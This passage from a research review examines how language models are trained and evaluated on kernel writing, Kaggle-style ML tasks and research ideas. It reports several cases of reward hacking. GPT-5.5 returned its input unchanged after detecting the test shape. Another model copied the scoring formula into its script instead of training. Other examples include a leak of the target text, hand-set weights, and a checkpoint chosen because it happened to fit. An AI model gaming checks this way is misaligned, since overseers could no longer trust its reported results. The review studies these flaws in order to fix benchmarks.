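These changes don't catch everything. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven general models and found cheats that don't tamper with the timer. One KernelBench task asks for a kernel that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote code that recognised the test's input shape and returned the input unchanged, for a reported speedup of 374×. This passed because KernelBench normally draws its random inputs from between 0 and 1, and testing more inputs from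 that range would not have exposed it. Zhang and colleagues exposed it by adding negative, larger and much smaller inputs.

They also found that KernelBench compared the kernels with an unnecessarily slow version of PyTorch. Recent Nvidia processors have a faster, slightly less precise mode for matrix multiplication, which a programmer can switch on with one line of code. KernelBench left it off for PyTorch, so a kernel could gain a large speedup just by using it. With the fairer baseline and stricter correctness tests, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, which is slower than PyTorch. None of the seven models averaged above 1× on any level. On sequences of operations, the slow baseline had inflated GPT-5.5's score far more than cheating had. Correcting the baseline alone lowered the score from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the stricter correctness tests lowered it by only another 0.03.

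GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch's faster mode on about half the tasks, with five separate tries at each and no feedback. Zhang and colleagues did not include CUDA Agent, which could test and revise its work. If CUDA Agent's baseline also ran in the slower mode, its 2.11× speedup is too high. Its improvement over its own base model is more reliable because both were compared with the same baseline, but part of that improvement could also come from learning to switch on the faster mode.

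### Searching with a fixed model

A developer can use the same timer and correctness test without training the model. Google DeepMind (2025) did this with AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop in which the system keeps a collection of programs, a language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator scores the new versions. Good versions become the starting points for further changes. As in Karpathy's project, the language model's weights don't change.

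Search requires no initial training, and it makes sense when one kernel is important enough to justify many attempts. In Li and colleagues' comparison of search with training, searching with the untrained DeepSeek-V3 gave a median speedup of 1.03×, and the best untrained model reached 1.17×. CUDA-L1 reached 1.42×, but it had trained on the test tasks, which gave it an advantage. By contrast, *CudaForge* (2025) reports better results on KernelBench than the trained Kevin-32B, using untrained agents that improve their kernels based on measurements from the hardware.

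Developers don't have to choose between training and search, since they can search with a trained model. But a faster kernel is weak evidence that training helped unless the study also shows what the untrained model could find with similar effort.

### From one kernel to a whole training run

AlphaEvolve sped up an important matrix-multiplication kernel by 23%. The kernel is used to train Gemini, Google's main language model, and the speedup cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The DeepMind researcher Alexander Novikov gives the same two figures in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*.

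The difference arises because a kernel takes up only part of a training run. If that part is a fraction f of the total time, and the kernel becomes s times as fast, the run saves

$$\text{saving} = f\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

This is a form of Amdahl's law. If a 23% speedup means that s is 1.23, the kernel takes about 19% less time. A total saving of 1% then implies that f is about 5%. (If the 23% refers to time saved, f is about 4%.) Even if the kernel took no time at all, the run would be only about 5% shorter. Each speedup also shrinks the kernel's share of the run, so a second 23% speedup would save about 0.8%.

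By the same formula, CUDA Agent's 2.11× speedup would save about 3% of a run's time if it applied to a kernel with that 5% share, and about 26% if it applied to kernels that took up half the time. Neither is a realistic forecast, because companies have already tuned their most important kernels and the benchmark measures speedup over general-purpose software. Saving 1% of a very large training run is still worth a lot of money, but it would take about 69 separate savings of 1% to halve the training time.

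Faster kernel writing could also help research by shortening the wait for new kernels, which the formula leaves out. Ouyang and colleagues note that FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the central operation in the Transformer (the design behind most language models), appeared five years after the Transformer. A version adapted to Nvidia's Hopper processors came two years after their release. Until a new design has a good kernel, researchers may reject it as too slow when only its code is slow. A model that could write that kernel in a day would let them give the design a fair test much sooner, even if the kernel didn't speed up any existing training run.

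## Training experiments: machine learning engineering tasks

A machine learning engineering task usually takes much longer to score than a kernel. The agent receives a dataset and a measure of success, writes a script that trains a model, and uses the model to predict answers for a separate test set. A grader compares the predictions with the true answers, so the agent gets no score until the model has finished training. Most studies take their tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, often through MLE-bench, a benchmark that packages 75 of these competitions for AI agents.

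Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the delay in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. On 60 MLE-bench tasks, which average about 4 million examples each, a script took 196 seconds to run. Unit tests for ordinary software finish in seconds. The training settings allow 6,400 attempts (100 updates, with 16 tasks per update and four attempts at each task) and up to 20 turns per attempt. If every turn ran one script, that would mean 128,000 scripts, or about 290 days of running time on the original tasks. Using many machines at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the total machine time.

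### Correcting for the time a script takes

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) kept the real Kaggle data and accepted slow checks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that writes a plan and a complete script in one go. Many machines run scripts in parallel, and the PPO algorithm updates the model as results come in, without waiting for the slowest scripts.

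This saves time but favours quick scripts. In one task, the model had to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. It settled on logistic regression, a simple statistical method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other methods scored higher but took longer, so their results arrived less often and had less influence on training.

Suppose ten machines keep running a one-minute script and another ten keep running a ten-minute script. Both scripts are better than the average attempt, but the slow one has an advantage of +1 and the fast one only +0.2. The total push towards each script is its advantage multiplied by the number of results it produces.

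| | One-minute script | Ten-minute script |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | +0.2 | +1 |
| Results in an hour | 600 | 60 |
| Total push | 120 | 60 |
| Total push, weighted by minutes | 120 | 600 |

Without weighting, training pushes the model twice as hard towards the worse script. Yang and colleagues multiply each update by the script's running time, which cancels the difference in frequency. The slow script then gets five times the push, in line with its advantage. (They also divide by the average running time to keep the updates from becoming too large, but this doesn't change the ratio.)

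The calculation assumes that a fixed number of machines works on each script. In the team's algorithm, each round starts more scripts than it needs and moves on once enough have finished. A slow script can therefore miss the update, and weighting can't recover its result. This may be why running times still tended to fall during training. The correction did help the model find slower but better methods, though the gain could be small. One solution to the pizza task took 115 seconds and scored 0.66.

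### Partial credit for scripts that crash

Small models also write many scripts that crash. If only the final score counts, a script that fails to load the data gets the same reward as one that does everything right until it saves its predictions in the wrong place. Yang and colleagues have an untrained copy of the model insert print statements after each main stage, such as "loaded data" and "trained model". A program then searches the output for these phrases. A script without valid predictions gets −10 plus 0.1 for each phrase found, while a script with valid predictions gets its real score, usually between −1 and 1. A script that crashes just after loading the data might get −9.8, and one that crashes at the end −9.3, so the model can learn from the difference.

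The copy that inserts the print statements stays fixed, because a model rewarded for its own print statements could learn to print "trained model" without training one. The model in training could still put such lines in its script, but they would add at most 0.7 points, far less than the roughly ten points gained from valid predictions. Partial credit made training faster. Some runs never produced a valid script, and this happened more often without partial credit.

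A script can be valid without being sensible. One task is to find the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment. When only the final score counted, the model learned to copy the scoring formula into its script and search each test tweet for the best-scoring phrase, without training anything.

### What the 22% measures

Yang and colleagues report that their trained model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger Anthropic model, by an average of 22% on 12 Kaggle tasks. Claude received no further training and ran for 24 hours per task in AIDE, a scaffold that organises earlier attempts as a tree and saves the best one.

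However, the team trained a separate copy of the small model for each task, using the grader's score on the test set as the reward, and then reported scores on the same test set. The result shows that training can find good solutions to a given task, but not that it makes the model better at other tasks. Yang and colleagues leave new tasks to future work. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* makes a narrower claim, that a small model can solve "an MLE task" better when it has enough compute.

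The reported score is also the best of 128 scripts from the trained model. Yang and colleagues reported the maximum because AIDE also keeps its best solution, but AIDE has to choose without seeing the test answers, whereas they picked the script with the best test score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 128 lies about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The trained model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.025 on the pizza task. If the scripts' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.01, choosing the best one would add about 0.026, enough to explain the whole lead.

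The 22% matches the average of the percentage changes on the individual tasks, if the one task on which Claude produced no valid submission counts as zero. The changes range from a 72% lower error in classifying leaves to a 35% lower score in matching patent phrases. Some of the gain comes from unreliable runs by Claude. On one task with tabular data, Claude averaged 0.645 over three runs, with a standard error of 0.315, while GPT-4o consistently reached 0.957 in the same scaffold. That task alone adds about 4 points to the 22% average. (The paper's text claims the best result of any model on eight tasks, but its table shows seven.)

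The choice of tasks also helped. Yang and colleagues used only tasks on which the untrained model produced at least one valid script in 128 tries, because it could hardly have learned from the others. Training then took one to three days per task on eight processors, or roughly 200 to 600 processor-hours. That much computing time could be worthwhile for one important problem.

### Learning from single steps

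Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on nine tasks and also tested it on tasks it had not seen. The model works as an agent, editing and running code over many steps. To avoid running whole attempts during training, they scored one step at a time.

First, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, worked through tasks that run quickly. Its prompts included varied ideas about data, model design and training, so that the examples would not all look alike. Liu and colleagues trained their own model to imitate these examples. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model started from a situation that the first agent had reached, took one action and received a reward. An invalid action or a crash earned −1. An action that didn't edit the code earned 0, as did a problem such as running out of memory. A successful edit earned

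$$R = \frac{m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{best}} - m_{\text{start}}}$$

where m is the task's own measure, "start" is the score of the original script, and "best" is the best score that people have achieved. If the original script has an accuracy of 0.60, the best human result is 0.90, and an edit raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.76, the reward is 0.06/0.30 = 0.2. This puts tasks with different measures on a similar scale. It also works for losses, because both differences change sign.

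Liu and colleagues report that the trained model outperformed an agent based on DeepSeek-R1, which is almost a hundred times larger, on three of the training tasks and ten new ones. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *ML-Agent* calls its performance comparable to that of agents based on GPT-5, at much lower cost, although the plain-language summary says only that it "approaches" leading commercial systems. The ten new tasks make this result better evidence of general skill than Yang and colleagues' experiment. But comparing the model with other companies' models doesn't show how much it learned from rewards and how much from imitating GPT-4o-mini.

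Scoring single steps also has a drawback. If an agent replaces a well-tuned model with a better design that needs a different learning rate, the score drops at first and the edit earns a negative reward, even if the next edit would have raised the score above its old level. Prime Intellect's speedrun agents made a similar mistake when they judged new optimisers before retuning the learning rate, and rewarding single steps could teach that habit. Kevin-32B's training avoided the problem by giving each draft some credit for later ones, but this requires running the later steps.

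### More tasks, with less data

Nine tasks are few compared with the 6,000 that Dai and colleagues used to train CUDA Agent. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) collects over 200 Kaggle competitions from two earlier benchmarks and from Kaggle itself. It sets aside 150 for training and 50 for testing. The six earlier benchmarks it lists offer no training tasks. Each task runs in an isolated container and comes with a grader and a copy of the human leaderboard. An agent can run code, see its errors and scores, look back at earlier attempts, and reset the task, as Karpathy's conditions for practice require.

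Qiang and colleagues tested eight leading models in MLE-Dojo. The models improved their solutions over several rounds but struggled with complex errors and long tasks. MLE-Dojo makes training tasks easier to find, but the agents' scripts still have to train models on Kaggle-sized datasets.

Zhou and colleagues, who work at Meta, reduced the computation needed by using smaller datasets. They had language models write new tasks based on 60 real ones, because cutting down the original Kaggle datasets would have changed the test sets and made scores impossible to compare with the human leaderboard. One model took the structure of a real task, moved it to another subject and chose a hidden rule linking the inputs to the answers. Other models wrote the code to generate the data, the grader and the task description. For example, a task about identifying animals in photographs became one about classifying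 road damage in blurred images from a moving vehicle, with 147 computer-generated pictures.

The result, called SandMLE, has 848 training tasks with 50 to 200 examples each. The average running time fell from 196 seconds to 14, which would cut the total from 290 days to about 21. This made it practical to train on complete attempts with GRPO.

The reward gives up to 0.1 for using the required format and 0.3 for a valid submission. The other 0.6 depends on passing a series of score thresholds, named after the median human score and Kaggle's bronze, silver and gold medals. A valid, correctly formatted submission that reaches bronze earns 0.7. Training with this reward raised the number of medals that Zhou and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model won in the final test from three to six. When they gave credit only for the format and for gold, the model won three medals, the same number as before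 training.

The final test used 22 real Kaggle tasks from the easiest part of MLE-bench. None of the training tasks were based on these 22. ReAct is the scaffold used in training, and AIDE and AIRA are two other scaffolds. The table shows the number of tasks on which each model earned at least a bronze medal, calculated from the reported percentages.

| Model | Scaffold | Medals before training | Medals after training |
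|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | ReAct | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | ReAct | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIDE | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIRA | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B | ReAct | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B | AIDE | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B | AIRA | 4 | 6 |

Medals increased in six of the seven comparisons and never fell, so the gains are unlikely to be all luck. But the comparisons aren't independent, because they share the same tasks and only three trained models, and each gain was only one to three medals. The abstract reports improvements of 20.3% to 66.9% over models trained only to imitate examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which correspond to winning six medals instead of five and five instead of three. The scaffold mattered about as much as the training. Without training, Qwen3-14B won six medals in AIDE, more than the trained version won in ReAct.

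A larger test on 62 MLE-Dojo tasks gave mixed results. The score is roughly the percentage of human entrants that a submission beats. With MLE-Dojo's own scaffold, training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score by 32%, from 29.1 to 38.6. Its share of valid submissions rose from 71% to 84%. If invalid submissions count as zero, that rise would account for more than half of the gain. With the AIDE scaffold, training hardly changed the 14-billion-parameter model's score, which went from 37.7 to 37.9.

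Practice on about a hundred examples at a time still helped with full-sized datasets, even though methods that suit tiny datasets often differ from those that suit large ones and the training could easily have taught the wrong lessons. This may be partly because the model learned general habits, such as testing its code and producing a valid file. It had little chance to learn when a long training run is worthwhile, because Zhou and colleagues excluded any attempt in which a script ran for more than 90 seconds from the updates. Scripts in the final test could run for four hours.

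### Charging for time

Yang and colleagues tried to stop training from favouring quick scripts by accident. The later reward-rate method by Tian and Yang favours them on purpose. Its objective is the long-run reward per unit of time:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{expected total reward}}{\text{expected total time}}$$

The method subtracts ρ̂ × t from each script's reward, where t is the script's running time and ρ̂ is an estimate of the most reward the agent could earn per second. The algorithm bases this estimate on the agent's earlier attempts.

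Suppose that one script scores 0.80 in one minute and another scores 0.85 in ten. Ordinary training rewards the second more. The first scores about 0.0133 per second, and if that is the best available rate, multiplying it by each script's running time gives time penalties of 0.80 and 8.00. Subtracting these from the scores leaves rewards of 0 and −7.15, which strongly favors the first script. This makes sense if the agent can use the nine minutes it saves for other worthwhile attempts, but less so for a team that wants the best possible model and has time to wait.

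A script that crashes on its first line uses almost no time, so its time penalty would be close to zero. Tian and Yang therefore give every failure a penalty of 10 and calculate its time penalty as if it had run for the full time limit, usually ten minutes.

Qwen3.5-4B was trained on 22 MLE-bench tasks, with and without the time penalty. With the same time budget, the version trained with the penalty scored 19.2% better on average, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. On a task about identifying who wrote horror stories, it used logistic regression and reached a loss of 0.469 in 5 seconds, while the ordinary version trained 1,200 decision trees and reached a worse loss of 0.727 in 13 seconds. Slower methods are therefore not always better, even when time isn't penalized. Those two scripts are single examples, but the 19.2% comes from average scores over many attempts.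 That makes it more informative than the best score from 128 attempts, though the model was again tested on the tasks it was trained on.

Tian and Yang also tried the method on the nanoGPT speedrun and report an improvement of 85.7%. This figure seems to refer to how far the loss fell below 3.28, not to a reduction in training time. The evidence is thin because there were only two repetitions of ten updates each. The two versions also used different reward formulas, so the time charge wasn't the only difference between them. The small model only described its changes, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a much stronger OpenAI model, wrote the code. Even this short experiment used a lot of computing time. Each repetition allowed 640 attempts of up to 25 minutes on eight processors, or up to about 2,100 processor-hours.

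### Small models and older rivals

The trained models in these studies have between 3 and 30 billion parameters. Some of their gains came from learning to produce a working submission, which leading models can usually do already. In Zhou and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made valid submissions on 95% of tasks, compared with 68% for the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models may therefore gain less from this kind of training. But the largest model trained in that study gained the most medals in ReAct, so the benefit didn't shrink with size within that range. Yang and colleagues suggest that training large models on many such tasks may require help from industry labs.

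The tasks, apart from the speedrun test, are also much narrower than AI research. A familiar method is often enough to do well in a Kaggle competition, and practice on such tasks is relevant mainly to the building and running phases in Epoch AI's list of research work.

Claims that a small trained model matches a leading one also go out of date quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o date from 2024, and companies have since released several generations of stronger models. Comparing a model with itself before and after training avoids this problem, and Zhou and colleagues made the clearest such comparison on new tasks. They didn't compare their training with a similar amount of training on ordinary software tasks, which take much less compute to check.

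## Training experiments: research ideas rewarded by experiment results

Kernel and Kaggle training rewards a model for code. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead reward a model for an idea, written in a few sentences, and leave the coding to another system. In earlier work, Si and others had found that language models' research ideas often look convincing but fail when people carry them out. A reward based on the experiment's result might correct that.

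### From an idea to a score

One model, the ideator, reads a working training script and proposes a change in plain language. A second model writes ten versions of the code edit and can try up to twice to repair any that don't fit the script. A cluster runs the experiment with the first edit that fits and returns a score, which is used to train only the ideator.

Si and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the post-training task, the goal is to find a better way to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems after it has already been trained on large amounts of text. The reward is the resulting model's accuracy on a validation set. The pre-training task is a modified nanoGPT speedrun in which each script trains for 25 minutes. The reward is the reciprocal of the validation loss, so a loss of 3.2 gives a reward of 0.3125. On either task, an idea that produces no valid result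 receives zero.

Some early ideas changed the attention mechanism in a way that let the small model see the text it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues prevented this by having the model predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time in the final test.

A good idea can get a reward of zero if the code that implements it fails to run. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own post-training ideas, 84% of them ran successfully, compared with 42% when OpenAI's GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. The reward therefore partly measures how easy an idea is to code.

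### What search found

Before training a model, Si and colleagues tried evolutionary search with three leading models, without changing their weights. Each round produced 50 or 80 ideas. Some combined earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline. For the rest, the researchers gave the model a sample of earlier ideas and asked it to propose something different.

Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the post-training task from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. The 0.6-point lead may be luck, because 69.4% is the highest of about 500 validation scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the best method by finding that a simpler algorithm than GRPO worked better in this setup and then tuning that algorithm's settings.

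Claude Opus 4.5 produced the best script on the pre-training task, which reached the target loss in 19.7 minutes on the speedrun's standard hardware, compared with 35.9 for the starting script. The human record at the time was about 2.1 minutes, so the search had turned up only a small part of what the contest's entrants knew. Opus kept improving as the search went on, while the other two models levelled off early.

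### Why the average rose but the best result didn't

Si and colleagues then used the same rewards to train Qwen3-30B, an open model, with GRPO. Each group contained 256 ideas for the post-training task or 128 for the pre-training task. Each pre-training idea ran on eight processors, so a group needed 1,024 at once. If every script ran for the full 25 minutes, the 68 rounds of training would have used about 29,000 processor-hours.

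The average reward rose on both tasks, from 0.253 to 0.343 for post-training and from 0.194 to 0.246 for pre-training. The best reward in each round showed no clear trend. By the end, 119 of the 128 pre-training ideas in a round were versions of two proposals, up from 51 at the start. One replaced a normalisation layer with a different type, and the other averaged the model's weights over recent training steps. The ideator also wrote much shorter reasoning before each idea, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run.

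Both averages were still below the reward for the unchanged scripts (0.480 and about 0.307). If every working pre-training idea had only matched the starting script, an increase in the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would explain the whole gain. Si and colleagues also describe this gain as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but those figures appear to be reciprocals of the average reward, which counts failed ideas as zero.

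The reward formula makes this outcome likely. The starting script's loss of 3.255 earns 0.307, and the best loss found by search, 3.141, earns 0.318. Going from a failed idea to an ordinary one therefore raises the reward about 27 times as much as going from an ordinary idea to the best one. If a safe idea works 95% of the time and earns 0.308 when it does, an ambitious idea that earns 0.318 when it works would have to work 92% of the time to match the safe idea's average reward.

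GRPO also gives the best idea only slightly more credit than the ordinary ones. In a group of 128 ideas where 46 fail, 81 match the starting script and one equals the search's best result, the ordinary ideas each get an advantage of about +0.75 and the best one gets +0.82. Together, the 81 ordinary ideas therefore influence the model's training far more than the best one does.

A higher average is the right goal for many uses of a language model, because every user wants a working answer, but a researcher can discard a hundred failed experiments and keep the one that worked. If the ambitious idea worked only 40% of the time, a group of 128 attempts would contain about 51 successes, and every one would beat the safe idea. The ideas the model settled on weren't bad, since weight averaging was part of the search's best pre-training script, but the model had stopped proposing others to combine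 with them.

Si and colleagues tried three remedies: adding earlier ideas to the prompt, rewarding longer answers, and penalising ideas that resembled those of the previous round. None brought a clear gain, although the researchers stopped these runs early. Their results also don't show that search is generally better than training, because the search used much stronger models and its prompts included the results of earlier ideas, unlike the prompts in the main training runs.

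### Training for the best result

Karpathy's autoresearch project avoids the problem by never averaging. The agent discards a failed idea and loses five minutes. But like the speedrun agents, it can discard a change that needed only one more adjustment. Little has been reported about results outside Karpathy's own tests. Noqta's *Andrej Karpathy Open-Sources Autoresearch* repeats a claim by Shopify's chief executive that a validation score improved by 19% after one night, but it doesn't give the details needed to judge the claim.

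Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed the training objective instead. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a model on a single problem and returns the best solution found along the way. The model's average performance doesn't matter, and neither does its performance on other problems. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which builds on the method, writes the objective for a given starting point as

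$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where R is the reward and the expectation is over the model's attempts. When β is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As β grows, it approaches the maximum. Leaving out a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the advantage of attempt i is

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\text{mean}(e^{\beta R_1}, \dots, e^{\beta R_G})} - 1$$

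A fixed β works poorly. If it is too large early on, training becomes unstable, and if it is too small later, the model can't learn from the small improvements that remain. TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each group, so that the weights are as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over half of the attempts. Here is a group with one failure, two ordinary solutions and one that is 10% better:

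| Reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.72 | −1.00 |
| 1.0 | +0.50 | −0.55 |
| 1.0 | +0.50 | −0.55 |
| 1.1 | +0.72 | +2.09 |

Unlike GRPO, which encourages ordinary solutions almost as much as the best one, TTT-Discover discourages them, so the model is less likely to keep producing safe, ordinary answers.

The method also lets the model start from earlier solutions, favouring those that have already led to a very good result, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested both parts on a kernel from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Each version made 25,600 attempts with the same open model, gpt-oss-120b. The table gives the running time of each version's best kernel in microseconds. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

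| Training | Starting from earlier solutions | Starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,061 | 5,352 |
| For the average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| For the best reward | 1,203 | 5,274 |

Reusing earlier solutions made the largest difference, and neither kind of training helped much without it. When earlier solutions were reused, training for the best result cut the time by 42%, while training for the average cut it by only 4%. This suggests that rewarding the average and starting every idea from the same script both limited Si and colleagues' main training runs. But these results come from single runs on one kernel, and writing a kernel is a much narrower task than proposing research ideas.

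TTT-Discover's results on other problems were mostly good. It improved the best known bounds on two mathematical problems but not on a third, and it didn't beat the best human entry on a second kernel task. On one of the mathematical problems, the best of 25,600 attempts by the untrained model also beat AlphaEvolve's earlier record.

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports that one or two training steps worked best on a set of coding tasks, compared with the 50 that TTT-Discover uses. The paper attributes this to its tasks giving useful rewards more often, so the model has less to gain from long exploration. However, it also differs from TTT-Discover in using ordinary GRPO, 320 attempts, and no reuse of earlier solutions, and any of these differences could also explain the result.

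TTT-Discover costs about $500 per problem in model use, which is cheap for a record-setting kernel. Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat the trained model as only a means to a solution, so the method is better evidence that training can help with a particular research problem than that it produces a model that is better at research. It also needs a graded score, so it can't yet help with problems that have only a pass-or-fail check or no check at all.

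### A judge in place of a measurement

Much research has no score of this kind. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues at the AI company Inherent trained a model on such research, using another model to judge its work. They drew 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. For each task, they removed one figure of results from a paper, and the agent had to reproduce it by running real experiments, with an hour and one-seventh of a graphics processor. The original experiment is often too large for that, so the agent has to decide what it can shrink and still test the same claim.

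The trained model, Faraday, has 27 billion parameters. It plans the experiments and leaves the coding to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5. Training therefore rewards Faraday more for directing the work than for writing code.

To score an attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 first writes a rubric for the task without seeing the missing figure. A judge based on GPT-5.5 then spends up to ten minutes examining the agent's code, actions and results, with the original figure for comparison. It gives marks from 0 to 1 on five points: whether the figure looks right, whether the results support the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests that claim, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it was honest. The reward is the average of the five marks. The judge also estimates how much each step contributed, which lets training give more credit to the important decisions. When Falck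 and colleagues removed this per-step credit late in training, the model's performance collapsed after about 50 updates.

A judge makes many more tasks available for training, and it can also check how the agent got its result, which a timer or a loss can't show. In one task, the agent had to train a small network to produce a regular signal. When training failed, Faraday's coding agent started setting the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the desired result and then chose a checkpoint that happened to show it. A program that only compared the figures might have rewarded both the hand-set weights and the chosen checkpoint.

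But a judge's mark depends on which model gives it and varies from one reading to the next, whereas anyone can rerun a script and check its loss. Falck and colleagues averaged three readings of each attempt to reduce this noise. Each update to the model's weights used 80 attempts, so it could involve up to 40 hours of judging. Averaging won't help if the judge consistently gives higher marks to work that looks thorough. Training will then produce work that looks thorough, whether or not it is better.

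Falck and colleagues think that judging whole attempts after they finish may reduce reward hacking, because the agent has no fixed test to aim at and never sees the rubric. They say this hasn't been shown yet. A model can still learn a judge's preferences from thousands of scores without reading the rubric.

The researchers compared the rubric judge with human experts on ten tasks. The judge and the experts ranked about 60% of pairs of attempts in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Two experts agreed with each other on about 65% of pairs, which means that much of the judge's disagreement with them reflects how hard these attempts are to rank. Agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks, because the researchers had picked tasks on which the rubric judge and a simpler judge disagreed. When the two judges disagreed about a pair, the experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time,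 which was not statistically significant.

The judge scored Faraday higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the 242 training tasks and 60% of the 68 test tasks. The test tasks are better evidence because they come from papers that apply AI to other sciences, which Faraday had not trained on. Before training, the same model with the same coding agent scored lower than all of its rivals, so access to GPT-5.5 doesn't explain the gain.

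However, Inherent designed the tasks, trained the model and ran the test, and it used the same judge for the test as for the training rewards. The scores therefore don't separate what Faraday learned about replication from what it learned about the judge. Human experts did prefer Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 comparisons, but these covered only attempts that the judge had already placed well ahead. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show what experts would prefer on average. Finding that out would take a larger study with randomly chosen tasks.

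## Transfer from coding training to machine learning engineering

Ordinary coding tasks are more plentiful than scored machine learning tasks and much cheaper to check. If practice on them also improved machine learning engineering, companies could get much of the benefit of training on research tasks without paying for so many slow experiments.

### Which skills the two kinds of work share

An agent that fixes a bug has to read unfamiliar code, find the fault, work through a terminal and keep track of its goal over dozens of steps. Machine learning engineering requires the same skills. For example, a training script that crashes because it reads a column of dates as text has an ordinary bug.

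Other parts of the work have no close equivalent in bug fixing. A test usually gives the same result every time, but training losses vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 0.0013 in the nanoGPT speedrun. An agent that runs the old and new scripts once each and keeps the one with the lower loss will accept a change that has no effect half the time, and a change that raises the loss by 0.001 about 29% of the time. An agent accustomed to test suites might treat that single run as a pass.

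Research engineers also have to choose which experiments to run in limited time. An agent with half an hour and a script that takes 200 seconds can run it only nine times, so it must pick the runs it will learn most from. It also has to make fair comparisons, for example by retuning the learning rate before judging a new optimiser, which Prime Intellect's speedrun agents did not always do.

A coding task is also finished when the software meets its specification, whereas a model's loss can nearly always be lowered further. The largest model that Zhou and colleagues trained on Kaggle-style tasks won more medals as they raised its turn limit, up to 30 turns. With higher limits, its work history often exceeded its context window, and its results got worse.

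### Gains on software itself

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from public software projects. An agent edits the code, and tests check whether the issue is fixed. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 3,606 similar tasks. The model's success rate on 483 of the SWE-bench Verified issues rose from 47.4% to 62.0%, averaged over four attempts at each. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, it rose from 25.0% to 38.3%.

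Snowflake, which led the work, says this took 43,520 rollouts on one machine with eight graphics processors. The 62.0% comes from the best version of the model saved during training, but the score stayed near 60% for 240 updates, so it wasn't just a lucky peak.

The team's main contribution was to make the training stable, and it used no new algorithm or data for this result. It first trained the model on only 160 tasks, all of which the model could already solve sometimes, to see whether it could learn them and retain what it learned. With two publicly available training setups, the success rate climbed to about 70%. It then collapsed with one setup, and with the other it fell to 36% within two updates before recovering. The final Arctic-SWE setup reached about 96%.

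One of the faults was that the software around the model repaired badly formed commands, so training rewarded the model for writing them. Researchers studying transfer could easily miss a fault like this and conclude that coding practice doesn't help with research, when in fact the training had failed.

### Scores outside the training tasks

Meta's *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) is an early study of whether training a model on software tasks helps it with other kinds of problem. It trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to fix issues from public projects, without running any tests during training. The reward was the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's edit and the edit that the developers had accepted, or −1 if the format was wrong.

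| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Short programming problems | 76.2 | 79.9 |
| Programs that use software libraries (two versions) | 28.4 and 29.1 | 28.4 and 29.1 |
| Working out a program's input or output | 60.5 and 61.9 | 71.6 and 75.5 |
| Mathematics, strict answer format | 63.2 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, relaxed answer format | 70.9 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge | 86.5 | 86.8 |

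The model became much better at following what a program does, which should help with debugging any code. Its gain in mathematics falls from 10.5 points to 2.8 when the answer format is relaxed, so most of the gain came from writing answers in the required format. Its score on library use was the same after training as before. The paper's abstract lists library use among the improvements, but the model only beat a version trained by imitation, which had got worse. This lack of improvement is the least encouraging result for machine learning engineering, where much of the code consists of calls to libraries such as PyTorch.

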